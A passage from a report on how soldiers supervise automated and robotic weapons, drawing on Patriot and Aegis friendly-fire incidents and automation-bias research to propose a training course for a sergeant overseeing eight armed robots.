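| A missile symbol | The software's description of such missiles covered models from all over the world, and a descending Tornado fitted it | Waiting, because the aircraft's path was changing and the computer would probably have relabelled it |
| No reply to the query | The Tornado's IFF had a fault that its crew didn't know about | A check of the IFF by radio after take-off |
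| A radio relay through a nearby battery | The crew's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States | A fuller picture of the friendly aircraft in the area |

Nobody had loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted type of query that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry counted this as a contributing cause. However, the most likely fault was in the power supply of the Tornado's IFF, so the aircraft might not have answered that query either.

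The Ministry of Defence says the crew had about one minute, but Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, says they had less than ten seconds. The two sources may be counting from different moments. The crew could have waited a little or tried the radio if they had a minute, but in ten seconds they could do little except trust the symbol or hold fire and risk being hit.

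*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that US Central Command found the crew had followed the rules of engagement and not been negligent. The British inquiry agreed that they had followed the rules, but listed those rules among the causes. It also criticised the crew's training, which had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised against generic threats but had not focused on recognising false alarms.

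### The US Navy F/A-18

After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, units began keeping their launchers on standby. Patriot could stay in automatic mode, but it couldn't fire until someone brought a launcher to ready. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) thinks commanders wanted a second check before each shot.

On 2 April, two F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier over central Iraq. According to Central Command's summary, described in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery reported an incoming missile to a command centre, which also designated the track as a missile. Seconds later, another battery detected a missile and concluded that it was itself the target. Each report made the batteries and the centre more confident. The centre ordered the launch of two missiles, which killed Lieutenant Nathan White, who was flying one of the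 jets.

Hawley gives a different account, in which radar interference had produced a false track and there was no Iraqi missile. The officer directing the battle ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found White's aircraft while searching for the nonexistent missile.

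The accounts may be compatible if Central Command treated the order to get ready as an order to launch, since it had that effect. Hawley's version is more useful because it explains both the false track and the launch, which the published summary doesn't. He also reports that an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for failing to stop the missile in flight. Hawley considered this unfair hindsight, and Central Command eventually announced that no discipline was warranted.

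The standby rule was a sensible precaution, but it depended on everyone remembering the mode. The patrol could make the same mistake if someone left G3 in a mode that lets it fire by itself and the sergeant relied on a separate lock to keep the gun safe. Unlocking the gun to get ready would then have the same effect as ordering it to fire.

If interference caused false readings on both batteries' radars, their agreement raised confidence without providing any more evidence. Matching reports from D2 and G3 could mislead the sergeant in the same way if both robots run the same recognition software. Even when they look at a truck from different angles, they share any mistake in what the software has learned about trucks.

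### Hawley's diagnosis

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. In 2004 the general in charge of air defence asked him how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

Hawley's explanation began with the designers. His article *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) uses the term "undisciplined automation" for automating whatever can be automated without regard to the effect on people, which leaves the crew with the remaining tasks. On Patriot, this meant noticing when the computer had mislabelled something, which is about the hardest job to leave to a person. Hawley wrote in a 2007 report that designers and testers paid little explicit attention to what the remaining tasks were, whether people could do them, or how to train for them. Tests had already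 shown that Patriot mislabelled aircraft, but the developers assumed that operators would compensate and never tested that assumption.

Engineers had also adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where almost nothing friendly flies. The mode was unsuitable for Patriot, which worked lower down, among allied aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of Iraqi missiles and some 41,000 coalition flights in 30 days. A largely automatic system would suit a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every missile engagement.

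The other half of the diagnosis is inadequate training. Crews practised set procedures until they could do them quickly, and the Army treated this as proof that they were ready. An operator could therefore be excellent at launching a missile but have little practice at asking whether the track made sense. The Army's inquiry criticised "rote drills" and called Patriot too lethal for crews with such limited training. The Army had reduced its crews' training and experience after the 1991 Gulf War, in which Patriot had seemed very successful. Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with an inadequately trained crew is, in practice, fully automated.

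Hawley has a stake in this diagnosis, because he warned about these problems in an unpublished 1992 paper and the Army ignored him. But the Defense Science Board and the RAF inquiry also criticised how crews had learned to trust the system, so the diagnosis doesn't depend on his account alone.

This explanation probably accounts for the Army's general attitude better than for the loss of the Tornado. Even a sceptical crew would have had a missile symbol, no IFF reply and a poor radio connection. Better judgement might have led them to wait, which would probably have saved the aircraft, but the IFF would still have been faulty.

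The sergeant can usually hold fire, because a truck at a crossroads rarely forces an immediate choice between firing and dying. This is a large advantage over the Patriot crews. But the sergeant has to judge reports from eight robots, while a Patriot crew had one system to understand.

### Patriot compared with the Navy's Aegis

Aegis, the air defence system on many US warships, has modes much like Patriot's, including one that fires unless a person stops it. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compare how the two services have used them:

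| | Army with Patriot | Navy with Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Usual practice | Guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default | Several qualified sailors work on identifying an aircraft, even when the system could do it |
| Attitude to the machine | Trust it and react quickly | Expect that parts of it may fail |
| Typical mistake | Accepting a wrong label | Misreading or overriding a correct one |

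The Navy's mistake in the last row is the Vincennes's attack on the Iranian airliner. Aegis had shown the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and intelligence had suggested that an attack might come that weekend. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the Army tended to rely on the machine and the Navy on people, and that neither approach is safe by itself.

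The contrast is less sharp than the table suggests. A Navy training manual from 1991 warned that IFF could malfunction and told crews to get as many aircraft as possible to check a contact that didn't answer. But it also told them to assume the contact was an enemy if time was short and the correct reply didn't come. A Navy crew that followed this advice could have fired at the Tornado too.

In December 2024, a month after CSET published its comparison, the crew of the Aegis cruiser Gettysburg mistook two of the US Navy's own F/A-18s over the Red Sea for cruise missiles. They shot down one, whose crew ejected safely, and narrowly missed the other.

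TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) system had failed repeatedly, and the sailors on duty didn't know it wasn't working. The data link that shares aircraft positions had also been dropping out. The ship had operated with its carrier group on only 7 of the previous 45 days, so its sailors had little practice working with the people whose aircraft they were protecting. Investigators also found that the crew hadn't challenged the captain forcefully enough.

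Some of the error came from what people expected. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that observers on the ship believed all friendly aircraft had already landed. The investigation blamed a "false belief" that IFF and the data link were working. The battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after someone radioed, "Stop shooting at us".

The difference in doctrine seems to explain what kind of mistake a crew makes better than whether it makes one. The Patriot crews believed their system when it mislabeled aircraft, while the Vincennes crew rejected a correct label. The Gettysburg's crew, like the earlier Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, took the lack of an IFF reply as a sign of an enemy when the cause was a broken device.

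These cases don't show which service's approach is safer. Two of the 11 US Patriot engagements in 2003 (18%) hit friendly aircraft, but those were two aircraft in 41,000 flights, or about one in 20,000. There is no matching count for Aegis, whose crews protect ships at sea and encounter different aircraft.

The Army later tried a Patriot command cell modelled partly on the Aegis control room. In a 2006 test of the cell, Hawley saw friendly-fire errors much like those of 2003. The participants had again been poorly trained, so the test doesn't show that the idea was bad, but it does suggest that putting more people around the screen is not enough.

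### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead people to do something because the machine recommends it, or to do nothing because the machine hasn't raised an alert.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students do a simulated flight task, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, the students who had it responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed the advice about 65% of the time, although reliable instruments in front of them contradicted it.

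Experts also accept wrong information from newer AI systems. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave six written cases and a language model's advice to 44 doctors, all of whom had taken a course on using AI. Half of the doctors received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. They scored 73%, compared with 85% for those whose advice was correct. No group worked without advice, so the experiment doesn't show how well the doctors would have done alone.

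The West Point cadets in the aircraft-recognition experiment seldom gave in to wrong AI advice, perhaps partly because they had committed to an answer before they saw it. People in the missile experiment by Holbrook and colleagues also answered first but still often gave in to a robot that gave random advice, though they had only a fading memory to rely on. Deciding first probably works best when the person has good evidence to decide from.

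On the patrol, automation bias would show up in the control station's log. Here is an invented example from one long watch:

| | First 20 requests to fire | Last 20 requests to fire |
|---|---|---|
| Average time before approval | 15 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Times the sergeant opened D1's wide view | 19 | 6 |
| Requests rejected | 3 | 0 |

The shorter time alone could reflect skill, because people recognise trucks faster with practice. The second row is more worrying because the wide view shows who is near the truck, and the sergeant can't know from practice who is there this time. The missing rejections could mean that the later requests were all sound, but someone would have to review the recordings to find out.

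### Declining attention to rare events

A supervisor who doesn't trust the machine too much can also miss an error, because watching for something rare is hard. During the Second World War, British radar operators missed signals late in their watches. To study the problem, Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved round a dial in equal steps and occasionally made a double step. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance During Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), he reported that they missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half hour and between 26% and 28% in each of the next three half hours. Most of the decline came within the first hour, so limiting watches to two hours would not prevent it.

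People are more likely to miss a machine's failures when they have other work to do. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people do two tasks by hand while a computer monitored engine gauges. People caught 33% of the computer's failures when its reliability stayed constant, whether high or low, and 82% when its reliability kept changing. When monitoring the gauges was their only task, they caught nearly all the failures.

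The sergeant is in the worst of these situations, with several jobs and robots that behave the same way hour after hour. At first, the sergeant's attention would probably narrow to the robots that send requests. The sergeant might answer G3 promptly and deal with D3's battery, but not look at G2, which is moving towards the stream without sending an alert. Response times to requests would still look excellent, so a commander would have to measure how long the sergeant takes to notice a change that sets off no alert.

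Telling supervisors to concentrate harder is unlikely to stop them from accepting wrong information from the machines. Hawley says it is unrealistic to expect people who monitor automated systems to stay highly vigilant for long periods, and the laboratory results mostly support him.

### Distrust after false alarms

People can also learn to ignore a machine. *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) found that about 90% of people responded to alarms roughly as often as the alarms were true. The remaining 10% or so responded to all of them or none.

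At the middle threshold, about 5 of the patrol's 25 alerts were real. A sergeant who matched that rate by responding to about 5 alerts, with no way of telling which were real, would on average catch only one real departure from the order and miss the other four. A sergeant with a map would do better than chance, but a busy one may not look at it before dismissing an alert.

Distrust would appear in the log as the sergeant taking longer and longer to respond to alerts, clearing several at a time, or muting the speaker. If the monitor keeps giving false warnings about the stream, the sergeant may also start to distrust and dismiss its warnings about the guns, although these come from different data and could be much more reliable.

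After the second Patriot shootdown, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and required its own approval for each shot. The restriction was understandable after three deaths, but it replaced too much trust in the system with almost none. Ballistic missiles often leave too little time for approval, so Hawley thinks the decision effectively took Patriot out of the fight. Iraq happened to fire no more missiles at the coalition.

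### Loss of manual skill

*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) groups the problems of supervisory control under two headings, loss of situation awareness and skill decay. A person who no longer steers a machine gets less practice at it, yet has to take over in situations the automation can't handle, which is when steering is hardest.

Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots' hand-flying was mostly intact, but they had more trouble with the thinking that goes with it, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument.

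A 2025 medical paper suggests that judgement skills can fade within months. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, by Budzyń and colleagues, studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. In examinations without the AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one growth fell from 28.4% before its introduction to 22.4% afterwards. The researchers compared two periods instead of assigning doctors at random, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the drop.

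Losing skill with the joystick may therefore be the smaller worry for the sergeant. The skills at risk are reading the ground, remembering where the robots are when the map freezes, and recognising a truck without a label. A sergeant who is losing these skills might take longer to get G2 moving after taking over, or might send the same automatic command three times instead of taking over.

Skill loss probably played a minor part in the Patriot case. Hawley complains that the Army moved people to other jobs before they became experts, so many of them had little expertise to lose.

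### Displays and procedures that could help

Requiring human consent is the most direct protection against a machine that fires on a wrong label. The Army later gave Patriot a control called Weapon Safe that requires operators to explicitly agree to each engagement. According to Armed Forces Journal, this has the same effect as keeping launchers on standby, but without the drawbacks. However, it doesn't ensure that operators think before they agree. Kahn and colleagues note that in some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was already in semi-automatic mode and a human confirmed the wrong track.

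A display can also help by distinguishing "no" from "unknown". The Patriot crew that fired at the Tornado and the crew of the Gettysburg both got no IFF reply and no warning that the IFF equipment was broken. If the patrol's friendly vehicles carry electronic tags, G3 should test its tag reader on G1 before the watch begins. When a truck doesn't answer, the screen can then show "no tag found, reader tested at 06:05". If the test failed, it should show "can't read tags", and nobody should treat the missing reply as evidence that the truck is hostile. After the Tornado incident, the RAF's commander recommended similar measures for aircraft, with an IFF check by a control authority after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of failure.

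Explanations from the machine are a less certain remedy. Earlier studies found that they helped people tell right proposals from wrong ones. But when Kim, Vaughan and colleagues had 308 people answer questions with help from a language model, its explanations made people rely more on its answers, whether these were right or wrong (*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 2025). People relied less on wrong answers when the model also gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

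An explanation probably helps if the person can use it to check the answer. "Matches military pattern, 94% confidence" sounds impressive but gives the sergeant nothing to check. If G3 instead reports "Canvas cover, six wheels, no number plate" and marks each feature on the picture, the sergeant can see that the supposed canvas is a load of hay. G3 should also list evidence against its label, such as D2's failure to confirm it. A fluent explanation may still make a wrong label more persuasive, so an army should test explanations on cases where the label is wrong before it installs them.

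Asking people to think before they see the machine's answer has better support. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested designs that made people decide before seeing the advice, wait for it or ask for it. Among 199 participants, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than simple explanations did. But participants liked them least, so soldiers' preferences are a poor guide to which screen is safest.

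For the patrol, this could mean showing each truck without a label for the first three seconds. If that lengthens an inspection from 15 seconds to 18, the answer to a second simultaneous request arrives after 40 seconds instead of 34, just as the truck disappears. That delay is acceptable for this patrol.

A second soldier helps only if they judge independently. If the sergeant says "G3 has a military truck, do you agree?", the second soldier starts from the same label, much as the Patriot command centre started from the first battery's report. It would be better to send the second soldier the unlabelled picture and ask what it shows. Mackworth's observers missed noticeably more signals after the first half hour, so the two soldiers could also swap duties every 30 minutes, as long as they don't swap in the middle of an attack decision.

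Either soldier should be able to stop an attack without first proving that something is wrong. On the Gettysburg's radio net, people spent minutes trying to work out whether the ship was firing at friendly forces, and nobody ordered a cease-fire during that time. On the patrol, one agreed word from anyone could lock both guns at once, and the sergeant could find out afterwards whether the alarm was justified. Soldiers will need practice using that word against a superior and a machine that reports high confidence, and an unnecessary stop should never count against them.

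## Designing the training

A supervisor who has only read about jamming, false alerts and automation bias will probably still be slow to recognise them during a patrol. The sergeant's work calls for at least five skills that take practice:

| Skill | On the patrol | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing attention | Looking at G2 between requests from other robots | G2 reaches the stream while the sergeant studies a gunsight picture |
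| Knowing how the robots fail | Remembering that an enemy can fool G2's satellite receiver | The sergeant believes a wrong position |
| Judging alerts | Picking out the one alert in five that is real | The sergeant chases every alert, or dismisses them all |
| Stepping in and handing back | Driving G2 out of a ditch, then putting it back on its route with its limits in force | Seven robots go unwatched, or G2 resumes an old route |
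| Deciding on attacks | Refusing a shot, or letting a request lapse | The sergeant approves shots just to keep up |

### What Patriot crews said they needed

The US Army has drawn up a similar list by asking soldiers who already supervise a highly automated weapon. Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, took eight known problems from earlier research and discussed them with the Army's air defence school. They then interviewed 29 Patriot soldiers, including operators, trainers and evaluators. Each soldier ranked the eight problems by how badly they could damage a mission, then explained how they arise and what training might help. A score of 8 means most damaging:

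| Problem | Average score |
|---|---|
| Not fully understanding how the system works | 6.9 |
| Failing to put important information together | 5.6 |
| Not understanding one's own role in the battle | 5.1 |
| Fixing on one thing and ignoring the rest | 4.8 |
| Losing track of the system's mode | 4.3 |
| Trouble identifying aircraft when information conflicts | 3.8 |
| Accepting the machine's advice uncritically | 3.0 |
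| Doing two people's jobs at once | 2.8 |

An operator with the top problem might know which setting to change after an order, but not how the change affects the rest of the system. The soldiers said they had learned much of this on their own, often on deployment, when they had time with the equipment. In the patrol, a sergeant might be able to tell G4 to stop when it loses its link, but not realise that G4 will keep driving if it still receives the station's signal.

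Soldiers ranked uncritical acceptance second to last among their worries, which is surprising given the shootdowns of 2003. Most said their training had stressed the consequences so heavily that they wouldn't simply go along with the machine. This isn't very reassuring, because someone who accepts a wrong label usually doesn't know it is wrong. The warrant officers, who specialise in the system, worried more about uncritical acceptance than the others did, although the groups were too small for a statistical comparison. Nobody checked the ranking against the mistakes soldiers make.

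Drzymala and colleagues chose six skills: working as a crew, making decisions, interpreting data, maintaining situation awareness, operating the system and staying vigilant. The patrol's list above leaves out crew work and vigilance, but a course for a sergeant who shares robots with a second soldier on long watches should cover both.

They also proposed seven training measures but tested none. Two concern knowledge of the system. Instructors should teach why it behaves as it does, and trainees should practise following the effects of an action several steps ahead. For example, if the sergeant sends D1 to look for G4, the crossroads loses a camera, the gap in the watch exceeds the 30-second limit, and the wide view is missing when G3 asks to fire. Trainees can work through a chain like this at a table, without robots.

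Soldiers should also learn early how their crew fits into the chain of command, practise each other's jobs before they deploy, and be taught directly how to share work. Many crews now learn to coordinate by trial and error, which probably lengthens their training. The remaining proposals are to teach soldiers where each piece of information needed for situation awareness comes from, and to measure the skills separately instead of recording only whether the crew destroyed the missile and spared its own side.

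### Hawley's case for expertise

In *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) had argued for a much larger change. They distinguish routine expertise, which is enough when everything works as it should, from adaptive expertise, the ability to recognise an abnormal situation and work out what to do. Drills can build routine expertise but also hold back adaptive expertise, as Hawley thinks they did on the Patriot missile system.

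Hawley and colleagues think it isn't enough to put the errors of 2003 into every exercise, because the next war will produce different errors, and trainees soon learn to handle by rote a fault that appears in every course. If G2 reports its position 30 metres off in every course, trainees will learn to check G2's position but may still miss a frozen picture from D1.

Trainees should practise under an expert who corrects them and explains why each decision was right or wrong. A crew learns much less from running through a scenario alone. Trainees should also get problems hard enough to make them fail, since people learn quickly from their mistakes. Instructors must have done the job recently and must also be able to teach, which is a separate qualification. They need a large stock of scenarios, because trainees who have done the same one about three times recognise it and start playing to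 beat it.

The most expensive demand is time. Hawley and colleagues cite an estimate that a novice needs at least 5,000 hours of practice to become an entry-level expert, and another of 10,000 hours. They equate 5,000 hours with two years of full-time work, but that would mean 48 hours a week without a holiday. At 40 hours a week for 46 weeks a year, it takes 2.7 years. They compared Patriot training at the time with two other programmes:

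| Job | Time to qualify |
|---|---|
| US Patriot control officer | About 8 months |
| US Patriot enlisted operator | About 9 months |
| Israeli Patriot control officer | At least 31 months |
| US air traffic controller for long-distance flights | 28 to 40 months |

The American enlisted operators spent more than half of their initial course on maintenance. Air traffic controllers, by contrast, had about two instructors per student in their practical lessons, one to coach and one to check skills, and then spent two to three years as apprentices.

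This comparison shows that other organisations train people for longer, but not that their people make fewer mistakes. The Israeli figure also includes officer training and time spent on other duties in a unit, and the 5,000 hours are an estimate for complex activities in general. Hawley and colleagues conclude only that eight months was too short for Patriot, not that either organisation has found the right length. Their conclusion is convincing because the Army's own inquiry had criticised how little training the crews had.

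Armies have practical reasons to resist long apprenticeships. If trainees remain apprentices for two years, a commander has fewer qualified crews to report. The best operators have to leave their crews to teach, and soldiers have to stay in one job long enough to make the training worthwhile. Army courses also tend to have fixed lengths, so everyone finishes on the same day whether or not they have learned the job. Hawley and colleagues suggest copying Army aviation, where warrant officers can remain pilots throughout their careers while other officers move on to staff posts and command.

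Completing a course also doesn't guarantee that a crew is trained. Hawley watched a unit prepare for the 2006 test of new Patriot software. It completed its training events, but individuals and crews missed their performance goals. He also found that officials reviewing earlier Patriot tests had often dismissed human errors as training problems to fix later, and that most were never fixed.

Heavy losses are a better argument against long courses. The Ukrainian brigade that lost up to 70% of its drone operators in a week couldn't have waited more than two years for replacements. Robots also change quickly, so some of what a soldier learns about their faults will be out of date before 5,000 hours have passed.

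Simulators can shorten part of the training. Suppose that on real patrols a robot departs from its order without setting off an alert once every ten hours. A trainee would see 26 such cases in 260 hours. A simulator that inserts two an hour would provide 80 in 40 hours, and an instructor would explain each one. The number of different problems a trainee has worked through is therefore probably a better guide to progress than hours of training. But simulator practice with frequent problems doesn't teach a soldier to stay alert for ten hours when nothing is wrong.

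### Whether experiencing failures improves checking

Instructors can warn trainees that machines make mistakes, or let them experience the mistakes. Two experiments at the Berlin Institute of Technology compared these approaches. Engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When part of it broke, an automated assistant normally raised an alarm and diagnosed the fault. The students could check the diagnosis against readings before acting on it. Everyone first learned to find faults without the assistant, and was told that it could be wrong.

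In *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010), an automated assistant gave half of the 88 participants a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. After 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, it gave everyone a wrong one. Of those who had already seen a wrong diagnosis, 4.5% followed this one, compared with 20.4% of the others.

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested a different failure. During training, about half of their 23 participants had an assistant that raised no alarm for two of the ten faults. All participants then worked for 100 minutes, during which the assistant missed two faults and finally misdiagnosed a third:

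| | Warned only | Warned, and experienced missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the fault at the first missed alarm | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the fault at the second missed alarm | 22% | 18% |

Experiencing missed alarms therefore helped a great deal at first. The other group caught up after a single failure, so one well-chosen failure may be enough to get people checking. However, 74% of all participants followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, and those who had experienced missed alarms did no better than the rest. They had learned to look for faults when the alarm was silent, but not to question a diagnosis. Bahner and colleagues report that in an earlier experiment, encountering wrong diagnoses made people check diagnoses more, but not look harder for faults when the alarm was silent.

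On the patrol, a trainee who has caught G2 crossing the stream without an alert may still believe D2 when it mislabels a truck, so a course has to include each kind of failure that matters.

Reichenbach and colleagues also found that the early failure made people check more thoroughly for the rest of the session, even though their trust recovered after about 20 correct diagnoses. They opened 97% of the relevant readings, compared with 92% for people who hadn't experienced the early failure, and didn't take significantly longer.

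People can open a reading without understanding it. Of the 11 people who followed the final wrong diagnosis, five had opened every reading they needed, but four of those five couldn't correctly recall what they had seen. An instructor who reviews only the log of clicks would think these people had checked properly, so it is better to ask trainees what the picture showed.

These results are promising, but the experiments were small. Only 11 people made the mistake in the larger one, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. In both, the test came within hours of the first failure, whereas a soldier might meet a wrong label three months after finishing a course. The participants also faced no enemy and had no weapons.

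Training won't remove the problem either. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that instruction can't prevent automation bias, that experts suffer from it too, and that simple practice doesn't cure complacency. This fits the Berlin results, in which experience made errors rarer but didn't eliminate them. Qazi and colleagues tested doctors who had all taken a course on using AI, and wrong advice still appeared to mislead them. Even a patrol with well-trained supervisors therefore needs gun locks and independent evidence.

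Units could repeat the experience after the course. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes exercises that test whether people notice mistakes in an AI's advice. The paper offers an argument and a healthcare example but no trial. Still, a unit could easily slip a wrong truck label into an ordinary exercise every few weeks, provided the guns are unloaded and someone explains the error afterwards.

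### A course for the patrol

The course below has seven stages. The hours and pass marks are rough starting values, which a unit should change once it has results from its own trainees.

| Stage | Purpose | Exercise | Ready to move on when the trainee | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One robot | Learn what it does alone and how it fails | Drive G2 by hand, let it drive itself, then block its path, cover its camera and cut its link | Predicts what it will do in 9 of 10 new situations, and takes over and hands back without breaking a limit | 20 |
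| Several robots | Divide attention | Run the watch with two, four, six and then eight robots, with pauses for questions | Names the robot nearest its limit in 9 of 10 pauses | 40 |
| Interruptions | Return to unfinished work | Add radio calls, a changed order and a handover to a second soldier | Resumes every interrupted check in time, in three exercises running | 20 |
| Injected faults | Check what the machines report | Mix missed alerts, false alerts, wrong labels and wrong positions with normal runs | Catches new faults of every kind and still accepts correct reports | 40 |
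| Lost links | Work with old information | Cut off G4, then all eight robots, then freeze the map | Says where each robot could be and deals with the most urgent first | 20 |
| Attack decisions | Approve, refuse or let a request lapse | Mix sound requests with bystanders, wrong labels, old pictures and three requests at once | Approves no wrong target in a day of mixed requests, and can explain each answer | 40 |
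| Unit exercise | Combine everything over a long watch | Use real robots and an opposing force that jams them | Catches faults late in the watch as well as early, and passes the unit's final test | 80 |

The course starts with one robot because the Patriot soldiers thought poor understanding of the system was the most damaging problem. Before the instructor cuts G2's link, trainees should predict what the robot will do. If a trainee expects it to stop and it drives on, they have found a gap in their knowledge that could easily have gone unnoticed in a lecture.

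*FleetScape* found that pilots' awareness fell sharply between five drones and ten, which is the reason for adding robots gradually, but it didn't test whether practice helps. Some trainees may never pass with eight robots, and the unit should then give them six instead of lowering the pass mark.

The evidence for including interruptions in training is weaker. Some Patriot soldiers said that exercises with many targets and frequent interruptions had taught them not to fixate on one thing, but this is their opinion of their own training.

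The best evidence, from the Berlin experiments, supports training with injected faults. In one exercise, the instructor might shift G2's reported position 30 metres away from the stream at 05:53, so that no alert will sound. At 05:55 D2 labels a hay lorry as a military truck. Everything else works normally. If the trainee catches the lorry but misses G2, the instructor shows D1's recording, in which G2 is beside the water, and asks when the trainee last compared G2's reported position with D1's picture. Next time, the instructor shifts a drone's reported position or freezes a picture instead.

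Trainees should get feedback quickly. Bahner and colleagues had trainees write down every fault they noticed and told them after each 20-minute session how well they had done, so they always found out if they had missed a failure. Some runs should contain no faults. Otherwise trainees may learn to suspect every report, and on a real patrol they would waste time checking the many that are correct.

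The training includes lost links because OFFSET's commanders were overloaded when their network failed, though no experiment described here tested such training. In the basic exercise, the trainee works out how far G4 could have moved while out of contact and which of its conditions are now unknown. When all eight robots lose contact at once, the trainee has to choose which to deal with first.

Attack decisions come late in the training because they depend on all the earlier skills. A trainee who can't divide attention will learn only to answer requests quickly, which is close to what the Army's inquiry criticised in Patriot training. In some runs, trainees should describe the truck before its label appears. They should also practise letting a third request lapse and using the stop word against an instructor who plays an impatient superior. Refusing a good target should be penalised much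 less than approving a wrong one, or trainees will learn to approve when in doubt.

The final exercise has to be long as well as difficult. Drzymala and colleagues note that Patriot operators work shifts of 12 to 24 hours on deployment but seldom train for that long at home, so they get little practice at staying vigilant. On a ten-hour watch, the instructor might introduce one fault in the second hour and another in the ninth. A trainee who catches only the first needs shorter watches or more practice at checking every robot on a schedule.

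The whole course takes 260 hours, or six and a half weeks at 40 hours a week. That is about 5% of the 5,000 hours Hawley and colleagues cite, so a graduate is a beginner who is ready to work under supervision. A graduate's first job should be as the patrol's second soldier, in charge of unarmed robots. Letting trainees sit beside an experienced supervisor before the course starts would also help. American air traffic trainees who had spent time in a control centre beforehand learned faster and failed less often.

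The course would still be expensive to run. The stages on faults, lost links and attacks take 100 hours. If each scenario lasts an hour and the same trainees can use it three times, the instructors need 34 scenarios. With two instructors per trainee throughout, as in air traffic control, 12 trainees need 6,240 hours of instruction, or the work of about three instructors for a year. An army could save much of this time by teaching trainees in pairs in the early stages and keeping individual coaching for faults and attacks.

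### What armies teach now

The drone school at Fort Stewart in Georgia covers part of the first stage. Military Times reports that soldiers study airspace rules and flight controls, then spend 40 to 50 hours flying virtual drones before they handle a real one. They learn to attack, steer through windows and cope with poor video. One soldier who had finished the simulators still called himself a beginner. Outside, soldiers fly through timed obstacle courses and over woods where they can't see the drone.

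Most of this is piloting, which the school exists to teach. The nearest thing to supervision is an exercise in which the instructor names an area to watch and asks the student for a flight plan. The school also has a 60-seat trainer, where soldiers on separate laptops fight in the same simulated battle alongside artillery and armoured vehicles. With different software, a room like that could probably host the middle stages of the patrol's course.

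A new group of specialists gets much more training time. Military Times' *US Army creates robotics technician job to focus on drone warfare* (2026) reports that ten warrant officers have become robotics technicians (job code 390A). Their course lasts 19 weeks, about 760 hours at 40 hours a week, and requires them to build drones that navigate without GPS or radio. They will program and repair robots and advise commanders at brigade level. They should understand far better than the sergeant how robots fail, but building drones doesn't teach them to supervise eight at once.

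A memo of 1 October 2026 orders the Army to add positions for robotics technicians and enlisted drone specialists (code 15X) to all applicable units, according to Military Times' *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (2026). Officers have had a separate career field in AI and machine learning since January, according to *Army stands up AI, machine-learning career field for officers* (Sampson, 2025). The National Law Review reports that a Senate committee's defence bill would also create a robotics command with its own career fields, though only the committee had backed this when the article appeared.

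The memo mainly adds positions in the two Army jobs, which already existed, and these will help only if the people who fill them learn to supervise several robots. The Pentagon's direction to the services on robotics careers, due by 4 December, is a good opportunity to define that supervision as a skill separate from flying or repairing robots.

Large exercises already give soldiers some practice with many robots. In April 2026, a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division attacked a defended position in Louisiana with robots before its riflemen arrived. News Anyway reports that a company launched 25 drones against bunkers, machine guns, wire and jammers, while others laid smoke. Two ground robots carrying explosives then destroyed the remaining mines and obstacles. The brigade commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, said every target had been struck by the time the riflemen got there.

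This is a good model for the setting of a final exercise because the robots had to open the way for real soldiers. But the published account doesn't give the number of soldiers controlling the robots or mention any robot that departed from its order. To train supervisors, the patrol's unit would need to record both, and to repeat the attack with the enemy jamming the robots before they reach the wire.

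Course designers could also learn from foreign units that already run several machines, such as the British soldiers flying the eight-drone test bed and the Ukrainian crews using Swarmer's software in combat. Training scenarios based on these units' records of what went wrong would be better than ones an instructor invents.

### Simulator or field

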